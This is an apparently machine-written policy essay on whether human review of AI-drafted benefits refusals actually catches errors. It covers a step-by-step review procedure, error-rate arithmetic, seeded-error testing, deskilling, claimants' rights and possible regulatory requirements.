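These findings suggest a procedure for a proposed refusal. The times are illustrative, and nobody has tested the whole sequence. The software may prepare its summary and draft in advance, but the official can't open either until the step shown.

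| Step | What the official does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the claimant's statement and a list of every document received | 5 |
| 2 | Opens the specialists' reports and the records of what she can do at work | 15 |
| 3 | Records a provisional answer to each part of the legal test, with page numbers, or "can't tell" | 4 |
| 4 | Reads the AI's evidence for and against the claim, with links, and a list of records it did not use | 6 |
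| 5 | Decides, or asks for another medical report | 3 |
| 6 | Writes short reasons that deal with the strongest contrary evidence | 5 |
| 7 | Sees the AI's proposed outcome and letter, and compares them with the decision and reasons | 4 |

This comes to 42 minutes. The list in step 1 should come from the agency's register of incoming documents, which includes the specialist's letter. A list made by the AI system could omit the letter, as its summary does.

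In step 2 the official opens the letter on page 212 and reads that the claimant can't stand for more than ten minutes. In step 3 the official records that her condition probably prevents substantial work, and cites that page. The AI's evidence in step 4 on balance supports refusal, but the letter is among the records the AI did not use. The official decides to grant the claim and explains in step 6 why the letter outweighs an older clinic note. When the draft refusal appears in step 7, the official can see that it conflicts with their decision and leaves out the letter.

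When the official and the system disagree, the claim should get a second look rather than automatically accepting either answer. Suppose the official alone would be right in 85% of claims and the system in 95%, with independent mistakes. They would disagree in 18.5% of claims, and the system would be right in about three quarters of those. The official would be right in the rest, and those are the claims that make the review worth the time. A colleague could spend ten minutes on the disputed pages, which would add about two minutes to the average claim.

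The procedure can still fail, because in fifteen minutes the official can read only about 30 of the 300 pages, at half a minute each. If a clerk has registered the letter as "clinic notes", the official may never open it. A claim with a badly organised file needs more time, and the official must be able to spend that time without being penalised.

### Lost savings and borrowed reasons

Whether the 42-minute procedure saves time depends on how long the same work takes without AI. If an official would need two hours to read the file, decide and write the letter, the procedure saves 78 minutes, or 65%. If clear grants make up 40% of claims and need only a ten-minute check, the average falls to about 29 minutes, not counting any second looks.

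An agency that had budgeted two minutes per file would lose most of its expected savings. It could have kept them only by accepting refusals that no person had considered. If it can't afford the longer review, it could ask the legislature for a simpler test, or openly let a machine decide where the law allows and have its officials spend their time on appeals.

Some officials will have AI write their provisional views and reasons too, and this objection is harder to answer. They can paste the file into a chatbot, and if the paste function is blocked, they can use a phone. The order of the steps makes this less tempting, because officials record their view before there is a draft to copy. Writing a few page references also takes little longer than asking a chatbot for them.

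An official who has decided a case and noted the reasons can still let the software word the letter, as Rodriguez does with some rulings, because the risk is in asking the software to supply the reasons.

Records can show the crudest evasion, such as a provisional view entered 40 seconds after the official opened a 300-page file. A supervisor can pick a recent decision and ask the official to find the page that counted most against it. Supervisors can also test whether the review catches anything by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in an official's caseload. If most officials are evading the steps, the most likely explanation is that they don't have 42 minutes to complete them.

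## Checking whether human review works across an office

An agency could adopt every step of the 42-minute procedure and still not know whether its officials correct more mistakes than they add. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments have mostly assumed that officials do. Green read 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None required agencies to test beforehand whether people could oversee the system.

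Green objects first that people are bad at oversight, because they tend to accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Police officers overseeing live facial recognition in London judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The second objection is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. If everyone assumes that a person will catch the errors, an agency can more easily adopt a system that nobody should trust, and blame that person later. Detroit police arrested a man on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators served as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision their leaders made.

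Green would require an agency to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the decision doesn't need more discretion than an algorithm can exercise, and that the algorithm is reliable for the task. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would also have to show by experiment that people can provide it, testing members of the public first and then practising officials. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process that requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

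Sterz and colleagues reach a milder conclusion, that the research on oversight is mixed. The evidence from Wisconsin supports this, since the bail judges there did better than their formula would have done alone. But if oversight works in some offices and not in others, an agency has even more reason to check whether it works in its own.

Later replies to Green accept the demand for evidence but treat oversight as a problem of institutional design. They start by assuming that any reviewer may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and add checks such as audits and appeals. These checks can conflict. Frequent rotation keeps auditors from growing too close to the people they inspect, but it also sacrifices experience. The replies also warn that a written justification can look more certain than it is, because people disagree about what a fair decision would be. For the same reason, a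 benefits agency can't measure how many mistakes its officials catch until someone has settled the right answer for each test file, and some borderline claims may not have one.

### Ten thousand decisions

An example shows why review can do harm. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions with an AI system that is wrong in 3% of them, and its officials behave like the people in Shaw and Nave's first study, who rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they consulted and 7.3% of the right ones.

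| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 300 | 9,700 |
| Officials reject | 61 | 708 |
| Officials accept | 239 | 8,992 |

The office ends up with 947 errors, of which its officials missed 239 and introduced 708. That is more than three times as many as there would have been without review. Only 8% of the officials' rejections correct an error.

If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, review at these rates reduces errors only when 0.202 × *p* is greater than 0.073 × (1 − *p*). This requires *p* to be above 0.073 ÷ 0.275, or about 27%, and few agencies would buy a system with an error rate that high.

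The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Rejecting a wrong output always produces a right decision, and rejecting a right one always produces a wrong decision.
- All errors are equally serious.
- Officials reject outputs at the same rates however often the AI is wrong.

The first assumption is optimistic about the officials in one respect, because some of Shaw and Nave's participants rejected a wrong answer and still got the puzzle wrong. The second is doubtful for benefits decisions. If all the outputs were refusals, the review would do more good than harm on the view that a wrong refusal is at least twelve times as bad as a wrong grant, and that view is defensible. The third is the weakest, because officials used to a system that is right 97% of the time might reject far fewer outputs, right or wrong, than people whose chatbot was wrong half the time.

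The example's arithmetic applies to any office whose AI is rarely wrong, though the example is not a forecast. At an error rate of 3%, officials must be more than 32 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one for review to reduce errors. Shaw and Nave's participants were less than three times as likely. If an official catches 60% of the errors, review reduces errors overall only if that official rejects fewer than 2% of the right outputs.

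Telling officials to disagree more often would make the results worse. If both rejection rates doubled, the officials would catch 121 errors and introduce 1,416. Yet Green found guidance that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which gives managers a reason to encourage overrides. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines in which the test is whether a person has "any actual influence on the result". The officials in the example had a lot of influence by that measure, since they changed 769 results.

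Review should aim for discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, like spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell a signal from noise from how readily they raise the alarm. The usual measure of the first, d′, takes the rates at which a reviewer rejects wrong outputs and right ones, converts each to a position on a normal curve, and calculates the distance between them. A reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones scores zero.

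In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants were much better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones when they received payment and feedback, with a discrimination score of about 1.2 compared with about 0.3 without them. Even with that improvement, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 16% of cases.

### What an office can measure

According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of UK organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, and only 2% report no oversight. These figures don't measure how many errors the checks find. An office could use several better measures, though each has its own weakness.

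| Measure | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate override rates for right and wrong outputs | Whether officials can tell them apart | Someone must first establish which outputs were wrong |
| Time per file | Files that nobody can have read | A long time may mean only that the file stayed open |
| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that officials catch | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |
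| Blind second decisions | How much the AI's draft changes what officials decide | Careful officials also disagree with each other |
| Appeal outcomes | Wrong refusals that someone challenged | Many people don't appeal, and hardly anyone appeals a wrong grant |

An ordinary audit provides little information about override rates. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. In the example, 1,000 audited decisions would include only about 30 wrong outputs. If officials had caught six of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39% (the 95% interval).

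Seeded errors are more efficient because each one tests whether an official catches a mistake. They should resemble the system's real failures, so a benefits office should plant summaries that omit an important letter as well as letters with a wrong date. The office also needs test files with correct drafts, or it will reward officials who reject everything.

Small samples still leave catch rates uncertain. An official who catches 4 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 20%, but the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 44%. A colleague who catches 8 of 20 has an interval of about 19% to 64%, so the manager can't conclude that the colleague is better. With 40 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%. An office could reach 200 by giving ten seeded files to each of 20 officials, but it would learn much more about the office as a whole than about any one official. The true uncertainty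 would also be somewhat larger than that interval, because results from the same official tend to be similar.

In a blind second decision, another official decides the same claim from the file without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. Suppose officials who see the draft agree with the AI in 97% of claims, and those who decide blind agree in 85%. The 12-point gap measures how much the draft influences decisions. The bail trials measured influence in much the same way, by hiding the formula's recommendation from some judges. The gap doesn't establish whether that influence is good, so a panel would have to examine the claims where the two officials differ. There will be many, because two officials who are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes disagree in about a quarter of yes-or-no claims, even if both read every page.

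Appeals are most useful when the office reviews them individually. A tribunal may reverse a refusal because of evidence the official never had, so the success rate of appeals alone is a poor measure of the official's work. But when the decisive document was already in the file, the office can check whether the official opened it, tell the official what happened, and plant similar omissions in later tests.

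### Planting errors in live cases

Seeded errors are safest in closed files, because no claimant is waiting for the result. The office can take a claim it finished last year, remove the identifying details, plant a mistake in the AI's draft and put the file in an official's queue. However, officials may recognise an old file from its dates and read it more carefully than usual.

Planting an error in a live claim is more realistic but much harder to defend. If officials catch 20% of 200 planted errors, they approve the other 160, and someone has to stop all of those decisions before they take effect. If that step misses 1% of them, one or two people will receive a wrong decision that the agency created on purpose. Others may wait longer while the office repairs their files, and none of the claimants agreed to take part. The EDPS's checklist recommends regular planted anomalies only where the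 office can test "without adversely affecting operator performance or impacting individuals". It would be hard to meet that condition while altering drafts of live refusals.

An agency could reply that untested review also harms claimants, because real errors get through uncounted. That is a strong argument for testing, but testing on closed files provides most of the same information without the risk. An office that needs more realism could invent a claimant and block any letter or payment to that person. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

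Because the test also deceives officials, the office should tell them that it plants errors, though not where. It should not discipline anyone over a handful of misses, which are unreliable evidence anyway because the intervals are wide. Testing also takes time, since 200 seeded files at 42 minutes each would take 140 hours.

### Workload and the freedom to disagree

A manager can calculate whether review is possible before measuring anything. Reviewing 10,000 proposed refusals at 42 minutes each takes 7,000 hours. If the budget allows only 333 hours, or two minutes per file, training will not make up the difference. The EDPS's checklist includes setting a maximum workload per shift and having operators do nothing else while they oversee a system. At 42 minutes per file, an official with seven hours a day for files could review ten. Difficult files should count as more than one toward the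 limit, or officials will hurry through the longest.

Officials also need to be able to disagree with the system safely. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A low override rate in such an office reflects obedience to managers. Where Australian staff did handle Robodebt notices, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

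The second look at disagreements in the 42-minute procedure helps here, provided a colleague does it and not a manager. An agency should not rank officials by how often they override the AI, because a high target would encourage bad rejections and a low one would punish good ones. Under the EDPS's checklist, staff should also be able to halt the whole system, without reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. This matters because an official who notices that the AI has skipped scanned letters in three files has probably found a problem that affects hundreds of others. When something goes wrong, the organisation should, according to the checklist, look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat.

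### Loss of skill

Good results in the first year may not last. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet must take over when the machines fail. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising work that AI now does for them.

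The clearest recent measurement comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed, but a fall of that size within months is worrying.

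Other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 review cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity, though this doesn't show that they have lost a skill. It also describes software developers who become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggle to fix even simple problems. No one has tested whether benefits officials lose the ability to assess a medical file. Beginners may be at greater risk than experts because they may never acquire the skill.

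Officials can keep practising if they regularly decide claims without AI. If they did this for one claim in ten, and each of those took two hours instead of 42 minutes, 10,000 claims would take an extra 1,300 hours. The office can also use these claims to measure how accurate its officials are without AI and whether that accuracy is falling. New officials could spend their first months working this way. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers, but rotation protects their attention more than their skill unless the other work includes deciding claims.

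### Telling the claimant and deciding afresh

The claimant sometimes knows what the office has missed. In a refusal notice, the agency could disclose that an AI system drafted the decision and list the documents the official opened and those that neither the official nor the system used. The warehouse worker could then see that nobody had considered her specialist's letter. She could not act on a general statement that the agency uses AI.

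She also needs a right to a fresh decision from a second official who starts from the file and can't see the AI's output or the first official's conclusion. Otherwise the second official may surrender to the same draft. Green warns that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right. Asking for a new decision should therefore take one step and need no legal argument, and the agency should continue any existing payment until it has decided again.

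Even an easy procedure will miss people who are too ill or discouraged to ask for a fresh decision. The office can reach some of them by choosing some refusals at random and deciding those cases again. The new decisions also serve as the blind second decisions it uses to measure how well human review works.

### What a regulator could require

The EDPS's checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and binding rules often focus on the wrong party. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a software provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't control a benefits agency's workload. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory testing while the Act was still a proposal.

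For decisions that can seriously harm someone, a regulator could require an agency to:

- test practising officials on files with known answers before using the system, and compare their results with the AI alone and with officials working alone
- repeat the test every year and after any major change to the software
- publish the catch rate and the rate of mistaken rejections, with the sample sizes and intervals
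- show that its staffing allows the review time it used in the test
- protect officials who override or halt the system
- measure how well officials decide without AI
- tell claimants how the agency used AI and offer them a fresh decision.

The comparison with the AI alone matters most, because it would expose an office like the one in the example. An agency would need about 3,800 ordinary claims in each group to show reliably that review cuts the error rate from 3% to 2%. Seeded files reduce that number, but officials who meet more errors than usual may become more alert, so the results will probably overstate how well they usually catch errors. Small agencies that use the same system and similar procedures could pool their results.

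If a regulator sets a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch, agencies could meet it by planting obvious ones, so an outside auditor should write the test files and keep them secret. If an agency can't show that its review improves decisions, it should have to redesign the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

### When automation with an appeal is better

Where the law allows it, an agency may do better to automate first decisions openly and spend its officials' time on challenges. If all 10,000 outputs in the example are refusals, and officials approve every one after a two-minute glance, the office spends 333 hours on review and still issues 300 wrong refusals.

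The same 333 hours would cover 476 fresh decisions at 42 minutes each. Suppose 476 claimants ask for one, including half of the 300 whom the system wrongly refused. About 32% of the refusals in this group are wrong, compared with 3% of all refusals, so each fresh decision is much more likely to correct an error. Officials who are right 85% of the time would reverse about 128 wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse about 49 right ones, leaving about 221 errors instead of 300. But if fewer than about 72 of the 476 had been wrongly refused, the fresh decisions would add errors overall, so the arrangement depends on whether claimants can tell that something has gone wrong.

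Green accepts decisions made mainly or entirely by an algorithm when the task needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. Green notes that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. The fixed winter payment fits this description. Someone the system refuses knows their own age and address, can easily point out a mistake, and can receive the money later.

The disability claim doesn't fit, because it calls for judgment and the claimant may not know which letter the system missed. The agency should pay for a review that it has shown to work, at least for refusals. If it can't afford one, it could let the system grant clear claims where the law permits. Every proposed refusal would then wait until an official has time to read the file. Some people would wait longer, and the agency would have to report the delay openly.
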